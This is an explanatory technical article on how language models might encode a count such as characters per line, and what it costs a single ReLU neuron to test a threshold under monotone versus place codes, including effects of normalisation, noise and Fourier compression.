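# Detecting that a quantity exceeds a threshold: one ReLU on a magnitude direction, or a sum over place-coded units

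## Numbers inside a network and the neuron that reads them

Artificial neural networks often need to track a quantity. A language model, which is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, may need the length of the current line, the number of items in a list or the size of a number in a sum. Many of its predictions depend only on whether the quantity exceeds some value c. A single artificial neuron can compute this because it adds up weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is too small. How many inputs it needs, and whether a different c requires different inputs, depends on how the rest of the network represents the quantity.

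Suppose that a document has lines of at most 100 characters and that the model has reached character 112 of the current line. A line break is now a much more likely continuation than it was at character 60. The model receives only a sequence of integers, one for each token (a chunk of text, about four characters long on average), so it has to compute the character count from the lengths of the tokens. This example simplifies a task that *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. In real text, the model also has to infer the line width c from earlier lines, which makes c a second quantity. Here c is fixed at 100.

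### The residual stream and its readers

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a network built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, a vector at each token position that is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A layer "reads" from the stream by a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding a vector. The stream does no processing. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

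The individual coordinates of this vector are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. It therefore makes more sense to ask which direction holds the character count than which coordinate does. A direction is a vector u of length one, and the projection of the stream vector x onto u is the single number u · x.

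An MLP neuron with the simplest common nonlinearity computes

a = ReLU(w · x + b),

where w is a list of weights, one for each dimension of the stream, b is a constant called the bias, and ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The weighted sum plus bias inside the brackets is the neuron's readout. What the neuron then contributes is simple: *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines a neuron's activation as one number, which multiplies that neuron's own row of the output matrix, and the result goes into the layer's output.

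A neuron's weight vector w is a length times a unit direction, w = ‖w‖u, so its readout equals ‖w‖(u · x) + b. The neuron reads the direction u in the sense that its activation depends on the stream vector x only through the projection u · x. A ReLU neuron is active when this projection exceeds −b/‖w‖, so changing the bias moves the threshold.

Real transformers also normalise the stream vector before each layer, and one step of the normalisation divides by a scale s that varies from token to token. A neuron that receives x/s is active when w · x > −bs, so its threshold on the raw projection w · x changes with s. Some models have no bias terms, so a nearly constant component of the stream has to act as the bias.

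The ReLU neuron is itself an idealisation, and the largest departure from what current models contain. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examined twelve models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, all of which use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two sets of reading weights, so it reads two directions where a ReLU neuron reads one. It passes one projection through a smooth relative of ReLU and multiplies the result by the other projection. The smooth function dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs, so a gated neuron can produce a small output where a ReLU neuron would produce none. It can still act much like a threshold on one direction if the second projection is steady.

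### Three codes for one quantity

We can divide the line into blocks of 50 characters, numbered 1 to 5. Character 112 falls in block 3, and "past character 100" becomes "block number greater than 2". The three standard ways to turn the block number n into a vector differ in how a unit (a neuron, a direction in the stream or a cell in a brain) responds as n grows. A plot of a unit's average activity against the quantity is usually called a tuning curve. Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, observes that tuning curves come in two main shapes, single-peaked and monotonic.

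In a monotone code, activity along one direction, the magnitude direction d, only rises or only falls as the quantity grows. In a place code, each unit responds most to one value and less to the values on either side, so the quantity is represented by which units are most active. In a thermometer code, each unit is active when the quantity exceeds that unit's threshold, so larger quantities activate more units.

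| Value n | Monotone code | Place code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1d | [1, ½, 0, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
| 2 | 2d | [½, 1, ½, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] |
| 3 | 3d | [0, ½, 1, ½, 0] | [1, 1, 1, 0, 0] |
| 4 | 4d | [0, 0, ½, 1, ½] | [1, 1, 1, 1, 0] |
| 5 | 5d | [0, 0, 0, ½, 1] | [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] |

The monotone column looks different from the others because d can point anywhere. If d were [0.6, 0.8] in some pair of coordinates, the value 3 would appear there as [1.8, 2.4]. The steps also don't have to be equal. A code that grows with the logarithm of n is still monotone, and testing n > c then means comparing log n with log c.

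The place column follows a scheme that Zorzi and Butterworth (1999) describe alongside their own thermometer code in *A Computational Model of Number Comparison*. Each number activates its own unit and, less strongly, the two neighbouring units. The value ½ for the neighbours is only an illustration. The vectors for 1 and 4 share no active units, and neither do those for 1 and 5, so overlap does not distinguish between distances of three or more. In the thermometer code, every number includes all smaller ones, so large neighbours resemble each other more than small ones do. The vectors for 4 and 5 share four active units and have a cosine of 0.89, while those for 1 and 2 share one and have a cosine of 0.71.

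Engineers also use thermometer codes. *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022) describes the encoding as comparing the value with a series of increasing thresholds, with one bit for each. The thermometer code is closely related to the monotone code. If five ReLU neurons read one magnitude direction with different biases, the pattern of active neurons is a thermometer code. Summing the thermometer's units gives n again, which is a monotone code.

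The names for these two codes vary between fields. In *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, Chen and Verguts (2013) call the monotone code "summation coding" and the place code "numerosity-selective" or "labeled-line" coding.

Telling the codes apart in a real network or brain is harder than the table suggests, because the answer can depend on how the investigator picks the units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for number-tuned neurons in 17 open language models. Ranking the neurons by their linear correlation with the number found only monotone ones, but the models also contained neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves. The mix differed between model families. Chen and Verguts showed the opposite error in a simulation where every neuron had a noisy response that rose or fell with the logarithm of the number. They sorted the neurons by the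 number, from 1 to 5, at which each responded most. Without noise, half would have preferred 1 and half 5. With noise, some appeared to prefer 2, 3 or 4, and the averaged curves looked like those of a place code, even though none of the neurons was place-coded.

### Probes, features and patching

Most of the evidence about codes in language models comes from three methods, one of which is the linear probe. This is a linear model that a researcher fits to predict a quantity from activation vectors. A good fit shows that the vectors contain information about the quantity. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that probes detect correlations, so a good fit doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

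A sparse feature is a direction that is active on few inputs. Researchers find such directions by dictionary learning, in which they train a small second network (a sparse autoencoder, or a crosscoder if it spans several layers) to reconstruct the activations from a few active elements at a time. The reconstruction is imperfect, and Sharkey and colleagues add that the method yields separate directions without explaining how they are arranged.

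Activation patching runs the model with part of an activation replaced by its value from another input to see whether the output changes. In the running example, one would subtract the average activation for character 112, add the average for character 60, and check whether the model stops predicting a line break.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes interventions of this kind as tests of whether a proposed internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour, on a specified range of inputs. Neither dictionary learning nor a probe can establish this alone. In the five-value table, applying the weights [1, 0, 3, 0, 5] to the place-code vectors recovers every value exactly. For example, the value 2 gives ½ + 1½ = 2, and the value 4 gives 1½ + 2½ = 4. A linear probe can thus fit a place code perfectly, so its success is no evidence that the network stores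 the quantity along a single line.

Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and obtained an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. They warn against concluding from this that the count lies along one line. They also found ten sparse features that each respond to a limited range of counts, much like the units of a place code.

### The claim under examination

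One ReLU neuron can test whether n exceeds c under either code. The claim concerns what the neuron's weights must look like.

With a monotone code, the neuron's weights can point along the magnitude direction d for every threshold c. The neuron's input is then a single number, the projection onto d, and changing c changes only the bias.

With a place code, the neuron has to add up all the units above c, because a value far above c activates only units that are also far above c. If the neuron gave those units no weight, it would be inactive when it should be active. Alternatively, it could be active by default and have a negative weight on every unit below c. Either way, the number of weighted units grows with the range of values on the weighted side of c, and moving c changes which units they are.

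The claim needs two qualifications, the first about what counts as an input. When place-coded units each write their activity into the residual stream along their own direction, a later neuron that sums several of them still has a single weight vector, and in that sense still reads one direction. The inputs should therefore be counted as the coded units that the vector has to combine, rather than as its non-zero coordinates, because rotating the stream would change the number of those.

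A place code can test for different thresholds c with fixed weights. The weights [1, 0, 3, 0, 5] recover n itself, so changing the bias is enough to move the threshold, just as in the monotone code. But these weights use units across the whole range, and they are rarely the best ones for a particular test. If every unit carries independent noise of the same size, the weights that separate two neighbouring values most cleanly are proportional to the difference between their vectors. In the place code, that difference is [−½, −½, ½, ½, 0] for 2 and 3, and [0, 0, −½, −½, ½] for 4 and 5. In the monotone code, it is d for both pairs.

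This arithmetic suggests that a network that makes many threshold tests on the same quantity should use a monotone code, with threshold units that read it at different values of c. That inference is much less certain than the arithmetic, because networks seldom use a quantity for threshold tests alone. Chen and Verguts report that a monotone code is better suited to judging which of two numbers is larger, and a place code to judging whether two numbers are the same. A model that wraps text has to make both kinds of judgment, since it must detect that a line is nearly full and also distinguish counts that differ by only a few characters.

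## One ReLU on a magnitude direction

Let n now be the character count itself, and suppose that earlier layers have written it into the residual stream along the magnitude direction d. The stream vector at the current token is then

x = n d + r,

where r is everything else that the layers have put there, such as the identity of the token. If r has no component along d, the projection d · x equals n. A neuron with weights w = a d, where a is a positive number, and bias b = −ac computes

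ReLU(w · x + b) = ReLU(an − ac) = ReLU(a(n − c)).

The neuron's output is zero up to c and positive above it. With a = 0.1 and c = 100, the output is 0 at character 60 and 1.2 at character 112. A neuron that tests for n < c needs the opposite signs, with weights −a d and bias ac.

In practice r will overlap slightly with d, so the neuron's input will correspond to a count that is too high or too low. Training can reduce this error by tilting w away from the directions that interfere most, as long as w · d stays positive. The same tilted weights work for every threshold.

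Since only the bias contains c, neurons that test for 50, 80 and 100 characters can share their weights and have biases of −50a, −80a and −100a. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, uses this to compute any continuous function of one number whose graph is made of straight segments. Each corner of the graph takes one ReLU neuron. Its bias sets the corner's position, and its output weight is the change of slope there. Two more neurons supply the first segment, so k segments take k + 1 neurons. Several threshold neurons on one direction could therefore keep the likelihood of a line break low up to character 80, raise it steadily up to 100, and hold it constant after that.

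If the code has unequal steps, so that the projection is some increasing function f(n), a bias of −a f(c) puts the threshold at c. With a logarithmic code, the output above c is a ln(n/c), so a 10% overshoot produces the same output at c = 10 as at c = 100. But larger values are spaced more closely. One extra character moves the projection by 0.095 at 10 and by 0.010 at 100, so the weights must be almost ten times as large at 100 to give the same response. The path of the vectors may also bend through several dimensions, as long as its projection onto some direction keeps increasing.

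Language models seem to represent high counts closer together than low ones. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-4B how often a token occurred in a list of 256 items, and averaged the stream vectors for each count. After the last layer, neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were less than half as far apart as those between 1 and 10. The low counts lay almost on a straight line, while the high ones spread over several dimensions, which fits the argument that one dimension gives too little resolution.

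### Excess, steps and bumps

Above the threshold c, the neuron outputs the excess over c, scaled by a, rather than a yes or no. This output multiplies the neuron's row of the output matrix, so if c is 100, character 150 has five times the effect of character 110. That may suit line breaking, where a larger overshoot is stronger evidence. A computation that should treat all values above c alike needs an output that varies less above c.

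Two neurons are enough. Yang and colleagues give the construction, which for a threshold c is

[ReLU(n − c) − ReLU(n − c − ε)] / ε.

The result is 0 up to c, rises linearly to 1 at c + ε, and stays at 1 because the second neuron's growth cancels the first's. Both neurons have input weights d and differ only in their biases. The minus sign and the division by ε are in the output weights. For whole-number counts, ε = 1 gives an exact step.

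The step exists only in the sum that the layer writes to the stream. Each neuron's output still grows with the excess, so someone examining neurons one at a time would find no yes-or-no unit. The cancellation also has to be accurate. If the second output weight were 1% too small, the result at n = 1,000 would be about 10 instead of 1.

No finite number of ReLUs can produce a true jump, since a sum of continuous functions is continuous. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, faced this problem in reading the digits of a number that records the preceding symbols. Their inputs were always either below zero or above a small known value, so they placed the ramp in the gap between. A narrow gap needs large weights. *The Median is Easier than it Looks* (2026) contains a two-neuron network that tests whether one number exceeds another. It is correct unless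 the two lie within δ of each other, and its weights can be as large as 1/δ. On a logarithmic code, telling 100 from 101 would take weights of about 100. The network takes the threshold as a second input instead of a bias, which is necessary when a model has to infer the line width.

Testing whether n equals c takes a third neuron. Yang and colleagues use

[ReLU(n − c + ε) − 2 ReLU(n − c) + ReLU(n − c − ε)] / ε,

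which is 1 at c and 0 at a distance of ε or more. The first neuron starts the rise, the second turns it into a fall and the third levels it off. For c = 100 and ε = 1, the three constructions give:

| Count n | "Exceeds", one ReLU | "Exceeds", two ReLUs | "Equals", three ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 112 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 1 | 0 |

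Each ReLU neuron adds one corner to the graph, so a shape needs as many neurons as it has corners. A ramp needs one, a step needs two, and a pointed bump needs three. A flat-topped bump, which detects counts between two limits, needs four. It is a step at the lower limit minus a step at the upper limit.

A deeper network can do the range test with one fewer neuron, but it needs two transformer layers. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) computes ReLU(t₁ − n) + ReLU(n − t₂), which is zero between the limits t₁ and t₂ and positive outside them. A second network then multiplies this sum by a huge number, subtracts the product from 1 and applies another ReLU. Setting t₁ = t₂ gives the test for equality. In either design, testing "equals c" on a magnitude direction takes more computation than testing "exceeds c".

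### How normalisation moves the threshold

In a real transformer, the neuron reads a normalised stream vector rather than the raw one we have used so far. RMSNorm, the normalisation used in the Llama models, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √D, where D is the number of dimensions (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first.

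Let R be the length of r, the part of the vector that has nothing to do with the count. After RMSNorm, the projection onto d is

√D · n / √(n² + R²).

This depends only on the ratio n/R and increases with it. Suppose training has set the bias so that the threshold is c when R has its usual value R₀. The neuron is then active when n/R exceeds c/R₀, that is, when n exceeds cR/R₀. With c = 100, a 20% rise in R moves the threshold to 120, so the neuron is inactive at character 112. A 20% fall in R moves the threshold to 80.

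Small trained models have had similar trouble. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) describes a transformer that learned to count on grids. Without layer normalisation or softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights that sum to one), it counted perfectly and generalised to grid sizes that were not in its training data. Layer normalisation hindered this generalisation even when the network only had to copy its input.

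Rescaling does not move the threshold if a component of the stream vector sets it. Suppose that every stream vector also contains a fixed amount k of a direction e orthogonal to d and r. A neuron with weights a(d − (c/k)e) and no bias then computes a(n − c) on the raw vector. Normalisation divides both the count and the fixed component by s, so the neuron computes a(n − c)/s on the normalised vector. The scale s changes how steeply the output rises, but the threshold stays at c.

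Yang and colleagues describe a related method for attention, which stores a number n by normalising the vector (n, 1, −n, −1). When attention averages over the preceding tokens, the network can often compute only n/i and 1/i, where i is the token's position, but normalising gives the same result. They warn that standard normalisation applies to the whole residual stream, so the stream's other contents add a scale factor that differs between positions. This makes the method unsuitable for its original purpose, finding the one position that matches n. Testing whether n exceeds a threshold c still works, because it needs only the sign of n − c.

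Normalisation can amplify a weak answer. If every coordinate is either δ or −δ and their mean is zero, LayerNorm turns them into 1 and −1, however small δ is. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses this fact in its proofs. But Yang and colleagues point out that LayerNorm can't act on selected coordinates, so the network must first clip all of them to the same magnitude.

### What counting costs under LayerNorm

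Shaffy and colleagues proved how normalisation affects the size of the weights that a model needs in order to count. Their model reads a string of spaces and letters that ends in a boundary symbol, and outputs the number of spaces. It has a single attention head, a linear readout that turns the head's result into a number, and no MLP. Weight size here means the length that the model's trainable vectors must be allowed to reach so that rounding the output gives the right count for every string of up to L characters. "Bare" normalisation has no trainable scale or offset, and "learned" normalisation has both. For a fixed number of dimensions, the required vector length grows with L as follows:

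| Attention | Normalisation | Vector length needed to count up to L |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | None, or bare before attention | Constant |
| Softmax | Learned, after attention | Grows as L^(3/4) |
| Softmax | None | Grows as L |
| Softmax | Learned, before attention | Grows as L |
| Softmax | Bare, after attention | Grows as L^(3/2) |
| Softmax | Bare, before attention | Impossible beyond a fixed length |

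Linear attention adds the same vector for every space, so the count moves along a line in equal steps. Softmax attention takes a weighted average. For a string of n spaces and no letters, the result lies a fraction n/(n + γ) of the way from the boundary symbol's vector to the space's vector, where γ is the weight of the boundary symbol relative to one space. The steps shrink as n grows, and a linear readout can't make them equal. The model therefore has to keep all its counts near the start of the path, where the steps are almost equal. This requires a γ of about L², and the model must then magnify the tiny steps by a factor of about L². The space's embedding and the readout share this factor, so each needs a length of about L.

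Normalisation after attention bends the path into a circular arc, which stays nearly straight for longer, so a magnification of about L^(3/2) is enough. Bare normalisation, which has no learned scale, fixes the length of the vector that the readout receives, so the readout has to provide the whole factor. With a learned scale, the factor is split between the scale and the readout, and each needs to provide only L^(3/4). Bare normalisation before attention limits the attention scores and therefore γ, so increasing the length of the weights no longer helps.

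Trained models partly matched the theory. When Shaffy and colleagues capped the length of every vector, the range of correct counting without normalisation grew in proportion to the cap, as predicted. With bare normalisation after attention, it grew as the cap to the power 0.68, close to the predicted 2/3. The learned scale extended the range at least tenfold for caps of 100 or more, but the range grew as the cap to the power 1.00, rather than the predicted 4/3.

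A threshold test needs less than recovering the count itself, because softmax squeezes the counts together without changing their order. Suppose orthogonal unit vectors represent the space, the letter and the boundary symbol. With n spaces and m letters, attention returns them in the amounts n/T, m/T and γ/T, where T = n + m + γ. If a neuron read only the space direction and had a fixed bias, its threshold would change with the number of letters. With a weight of 1 on the space direction and −c/γ on the boundary direction, the readout is (n − c)/T, which is positive exactly when n exceeds c. The boundary symbol acts as the constant component.

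The required precision still grows with length, because the readout for n = c + 1 is only 1/T. Shaffy and colleagues found the same trade-off in a classifier that has a separate score for each count. Its weights can stay bounded under every arrangement in the table, but in their trained classifiers the smallest margin between the correct count's score and the next-highest score fell from about a thousandth at L = 100 to about a millionth at L = 1,000.

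### Smooth and gated neurons

Many transformers replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU returns −0.16 for z = −1, 0.84 for z = 1 and 1.95 for z = 2, so it differs from ReLU mainly within about two units of zero. The width of this range in characters depends on a. If the readout rises by 1 per character, the range extends about two characters to either side of the threshold, and if it rises by 0.1 per character, about twenty. Larger weights again make the threshold sharper.

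The gated neurons in the Llama models follow a design called SwiGLU. Sun and colleagues write a layer's output as

W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)),

where x is the normalised stream vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(z) is z divided by 1 + e^(−z). A neuron's two sets of reading weights are its rows of W_gate and W_up. With a steady value from W_up, its output is a slightly blurred ramp. If both rows read the count against the same threshold, the output well above c grows with the square of the excess, so an overshoot of 20 counts four times as much as one of 10.

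Some trained models square a quantity in this way, although no one has shown them doing it for counts. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found an early MLP layer in which the two rows of certain neurons are nearly parallel. For a few tokens, the layer's output in certain coordinates is roughly a large constant times the square of the projection onto one direction.

### Thresholds without bias terms

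The SwiGLU formula that Sun and colleagues give for the Llama family contains no biases. They add that Llama's design strongly influenced the Qwen and Mistral models, so those families' MLPs are likely to be bias-free too, though individual releases may differ.

Without biases, a neuron that reads only d cannot have its threshold at 100 characters. As Yang and colleagues note, multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A neuron with weights a d therefore has its threshold at n = 0 for every positive a. To move the threshold, the neuron must also read the constant component ke from the normalisation argument. Neurons with different thresholds then have different weights on e, so their weight vectors point in different directions in the plane of d and e, whereas with biases they would be parallel. Unlike thresholds set by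 biases, these thresholds don't shift when normalisation rescales the stream.

There is good evidence that language models maintain constants of this sort. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few coordinates of the stream take very large values at a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B the largest was around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median, and it varied little from text to text. Setting four such values to zero at one layer cut the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages changed almost nothing, as we would expect if they act as biases.

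These values occur mainly at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops, so a neuron at an ordinary token in the middle of a line can't read them directly. Attention could carry a constant there. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that attention concentrates on these few tokens, and that they contribute nearly the same thing to every token that attends to them. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the stream vector at such a token is also steady, keeping nearly the same direction across different tasks and through the middle layers.

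The link to MLP thresholds is still a conjecture. GPT-2 has massive activations even though its MLPs have biases, so a lack of MLP biases can't be the only reason for them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained models with explicit bias vectors in the attention layers, the massive activations disappeared, which suggests that their main role is in attention. Halving the constant component of the stream in a neuron's input would test the conjecture directly. If the neuron's threshold of 100 depends on that component, the threshold should move to 50.

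## The same test on a place code

The simplest place code is one-hot, meaning that the count n fully activates unit n and no other unit. Suppose that each unit i writes along its own direction uᵢ in the residual stream and that these directions are orthogonal. The stream vector is then x = uₙ + r, where r is the unrelated content. If r has no component along any of the uᵢ, a neuron can test for n > c with the weights

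w = u₍c+1₎ + u₍c+2₎ + … + u_N,

where N is the largest possible count. The readout w · x is 1 if n exceeds c, because uₙ is then one of the terms in the sum, and 0 if it doesn't. One ReLU neuron with no bias is enough. With N = 150 and c = 100 the sum has 50 terms, and all of them are necessary. Without u₁₁₂, the neuron would fail at character 112 and nowhere else.

The output is an exact step, with the same value at character 101 as at character 150. On a magnitude direction, one neuron gives a ramp, and a step takes two. The place code therefore doesn't need more neurons for this test, but it does need more weights, and different ones for each threshold. Neurons that test for 50, 80 and 100 characters must weight 100, 70 and 50 units. Their weight vectors point in different directions (those for 50 and 100 have a cosine of 0.71), although changing c by one character adds or removes only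 one unit.

The test still works when the units overlap. In the five-value place code from the first section, where each value also half-activates its neighbours, the weights [0, 0, 1, 1, 1] for c = 2 produce readouts of 0, ½, 1½, 2 and 1½ for the values 1 to 5. The value 2 gets ½ because it half-activates unit 3. A bias of −½ removes this leak and leaves outputs of 0, 0, 1, 1½ and 1. The leak is ½ for every c, so, unlike in a monotone code, the bias stays fixed and the weights set the threshold.

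A single neuron can test whether n equals c with a weight on unit c alone. With the overlapping units, a bias of −½ again keeps the neuron's output at zero for the neighbouring values. The same test took three ReLU neurons on a magnitude direction. Testing whether a count lies between two limits took four, but on a place code one neuron can do it by adding up the units between the limits.

### How many labellings each code allows

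One neuron on a one-hot code can pick out any set of values, such as the months with 31 days, but this flexibility means it has more to learn. A labelling assigns yes or no to each of N values. On a one-hot code, each value has its own weight, whose sign can be set independently, so all 2^N labellings are possible. For a neuron whose readout increases along one direction, labellings can differ only in where "no" turns into "yes". The change can come before the first value, after the last, or in one of the N − 1 gaps between, so there are N + 1 labellings.

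Purdue University's machine learning course *ECE595 / STAT598* gives the same N + 1 for a threshold on a line, and N²/2 + N/2 + 1 for an interval. For 150 counts, there are 151 threshold labellings and 11,326 interval labellings, out of about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ possible labellings. If the readout can fall as well as rise, the number of threshold labellings increases only to 300.

Suppose the network has seen two training examples, a line that should break at character 112 and one that should not break at character 80. If the readout increases with n, the answer must be yes for every count from 112 up and no for every count up to 80, which leaves only the 31 counts in between undetermined. On a one-hot code, the two examples determine the answer only for those two counts and leave the other 148 undetermined. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight in proportion to the activity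 of its input, so the weight on unit 130 keeps its initial value until the network sees an example at exactly 130 characters.

This is less true when units overlap, since an example at 130 also trains the weights on units 129 and 131. Overlap doesn't reduce the number of possible labellings, but irregular ones need much larger weights. Suppose there are 150 values, with the same half-active neighbours as before, and the readout must be at least 1 on every even value and at most −1 on every odd one. Neighbouring contributions almost cancel, so some weights have to be as large as 5,700. A threshold test with the same margins needs weights of 2 and a bias of −2. A network that learns with small weights will therefore tend to treat neighbouring values alike, especially if the tuning curves are wide. But it still needs examples from every part of the range, because no unit responds to all the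 values above c.

### What noise does to the sum

Each extra unit in the sum also adds noise. Let N be 150 and c be 100, and suppose every dimension of the stream has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. To make the codes comparable, let the longest noise-free vector in each have length 1. Every count in the one-hot code then has a vector of length 1, and the vector for n in the monotone code is (n/150)d.

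With equal weights on the 50 upper units, the readout averages 1 for every count above the threshold c and 0 for every count below it, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 × √50, or 0.71. If the neuron's boundary is at ½, the noise pushes the readout to the wrong side 24% of the time, however far the count is from c.

The linear weights that best separate the two groups also use the lower units. Weights of 2/3 on the 50 units above c and −1/3 on the 100 units below keep the gap between yes and no at 1 but reduce the noise to 0.58, which lowers the error rate to 19%.

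For the monotone code, the neuron reads only d, so it picks up noise of 0.1 from one dimension. Neighbouring counts are 1/150 apart, so everything depends on how far n is from the boundary, which lies midway between 100 and 101:

| Count n | One-hot code, equal weights | One-hot code, best linear weights | Monotone code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 24% | 19% | 49% |
| 106 | 24% | 19% | 36% |
| 112 | 24% | 19% | 22% |
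| 120 | 24% | 19% | 10% |
| 130 | 24% | 19% | 2% |
| 150 | 24% | 19% | 0.05% |

Just above the threshold, the monotone code is barely better than chance. From character 114 upward, it is more accurate than the place code with the best weights. If all 150 counts are equally common, the monotone code's average error is about 8%.

These figures depend on the set-up. The monotone code uses its full length only at count 150. If the counts ran from −d to d instead of from 0 to d, they would be twice as far apart, and the error would fall to 2% at a distance of 15 counts instead of 30. But no such adjustment gives good resolution next to the threshold. A 2% error at count 101 in the original set-up would require neighbouring counts to be 0.4 apart, which would give the vector for 150 a length of 60. Gurnee and colleagues make this argument against a one-dimensional code for character counts. They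 argue that telling neighbours apart reliably would require a huge range of vector lengths, and that normalisation makes the problem worse by discarding length.

Having so many units makes the place code less accurate. If 15 units each covered a block of ten counts, the best linear weights would give an error of 0.3% at every count, but c would have to fall on the edge of a block.

A better remedy is to filter noise from the units before adding them. Suppose an earlier layer has one ReLU neuron for each of the 50 upper units, with a bias of −0.5. Only noise of five standard deviations or more would let an inactive unit through or block an active one. A later neuron that checks whether anything got through is wrong at most about once in 70,000 cases. This error rate is far lower than either code achieved with a single neuron, and it holds right up to the threshold. The monotone code can't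 be filtered this way, because noise along d is indistinguishable from a change in the count.

Cleaning the units takes 50 extra neurons and another layer. The summed readout is excellent for a neuron that reads cleaned units, which are silent when they should be, but poor for one that reads the raw stream. This difference matters when we interpret sparse features. In the dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used, each feature's activation is a linear readout followed by a thresholding function, so a researcher who adds up the features above c is adding cleaned units. The model's own neurons receive the raw stream vector, unless an earlier layer has done some cleaning.

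Converting the raw place code into a magnitude first, with a weight of i on each unit i, leaves too much noise. The resulting count is right on average, but in this example its noise has a standard deviation of 107 characters, and still 53 when the weights are centred on zero. The conversion becomes practical once the units are clean, and a network can then make all its threshold tests on one direction.

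Noise can also enter earlier, if the network miscounts. Gurnee and colleagues remark that orthogonal directions would not be robust to such errors. If the network counts 131 characters in a line of 130, the resulting vector would be orthogonal to the correct one. The test for n > 100 would still work, since its sum includes both units, but a test for n = 130 would fail. If the units overlapped, the test for n = 130 could still partly succeed.

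### A place code in fewer dimensions

A model that gave each count its own orthogonal direction would need 150 dimensions for one quantity. It can use fewer by letting the directions overlap, which turns the place code into a curve in a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised set of vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. The best approximation in k dimensions keeps the k largest Fourier components of the similarity pattern, which are the sine and cosine waves that contribute most to it. Dropping the faster waves causes ringing, in which a unit's response falls below zero some way from its preferred value and rises again further out. Gurnee and colleagues also measured ringing in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

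To see what this does to a threshold test, spread the 150 counts once round a circle, 2.4° apart, and keep three harmonics. These are the waves that complete one, two and three cycles per turn, and each has a sine and a cosine, so the code has six dimensions:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ).

Let θ be the angle past the threshold, so that half of the circle should give 1 and the other half 0. With the zero point midway between counts 75 and 76, this is a test for n > 75. A weighted sum of the six coordinates plus a bias can only produce combinations of these waves. The one that fits the step best, by least squares, is

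½ + (2/π)(sin θ + ⅓ sin 3θ).

The test's output rises from −0.10 at 45° before the threshold to ½ at the threshold and 1.10 at 45° after it. This rise spans a quarter of the circle, or about 38 counts. The output then dips to 0.92 at 90° past the threshold and returns to 1.10 at 135°, before falling again where the highest count meets the lowest. On the half of the circle below the threshold, it swings between −0.10 and 0.08.

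All of these swings stay on the correct side of ½, so the neuron classifies all 150 counts correctly if its bias puts the boundary there. The ripple reduces the readout's distance from the boundary to 0.42 at 90°, compared with 0.5 for a perfect step. The slow rise reduces it much more, to only 0.027 at counts 75 and 76. In a one-hot code, every count would be 0.5 from the boundary.

Extra harmonics make the step steeper. If the highest harmonic K is odd, the rise takes 1/(K + 1) of the circle, so 15 harmonics, or 30 dimensions, shorten it to about nine counts. The overshoot gets narrower but stays near 9% of the step's height, which is known as the Gibbs phenomenon.

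A network could avoid the ripple by using smaller weights. Multiplying the first harmonic's weight by ¾ and the third's by ¼ gives a readout that climbs smoothly for half of the circle and never exceeds 0.92. This smooth readout is only half as steep at the threshold and is never further from ½ than the rippled one. But if every dimension is equally noisy, the rippled readout has about 40% more noise. The rippled readout is therefore more reliable only within about 56° of the threshold, and less reliable beyond that. Some ripple is worth having when the difficult cases are close to c.

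Moving the threshold by an angle φ requires rotating the weights by φ in the plane of the first harmonic and by 3φ in the plane of the third. The bias stays the same as long as half of the circle lies above the threshold. So even in this compressed code, a new c needs new weights. The alternative is to keep the weights and rotate the vectors. Gurnee and colleagues prove that in the Fourier construction, a single linear map takes each value's vector to the next value's. A model can use such maps when c varies, as the line width does from one document to another.

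### A monotone direction inside a curved code

The readout along a single direction can't be monotone around a closed loop, because it has to return to its starting value. But there is no reason to expect character counts to form a loop, since a line of 150 characters has little in common with a line of one. If the curve doesn't close, it can keep all its bends and still rise steadily along one direction.

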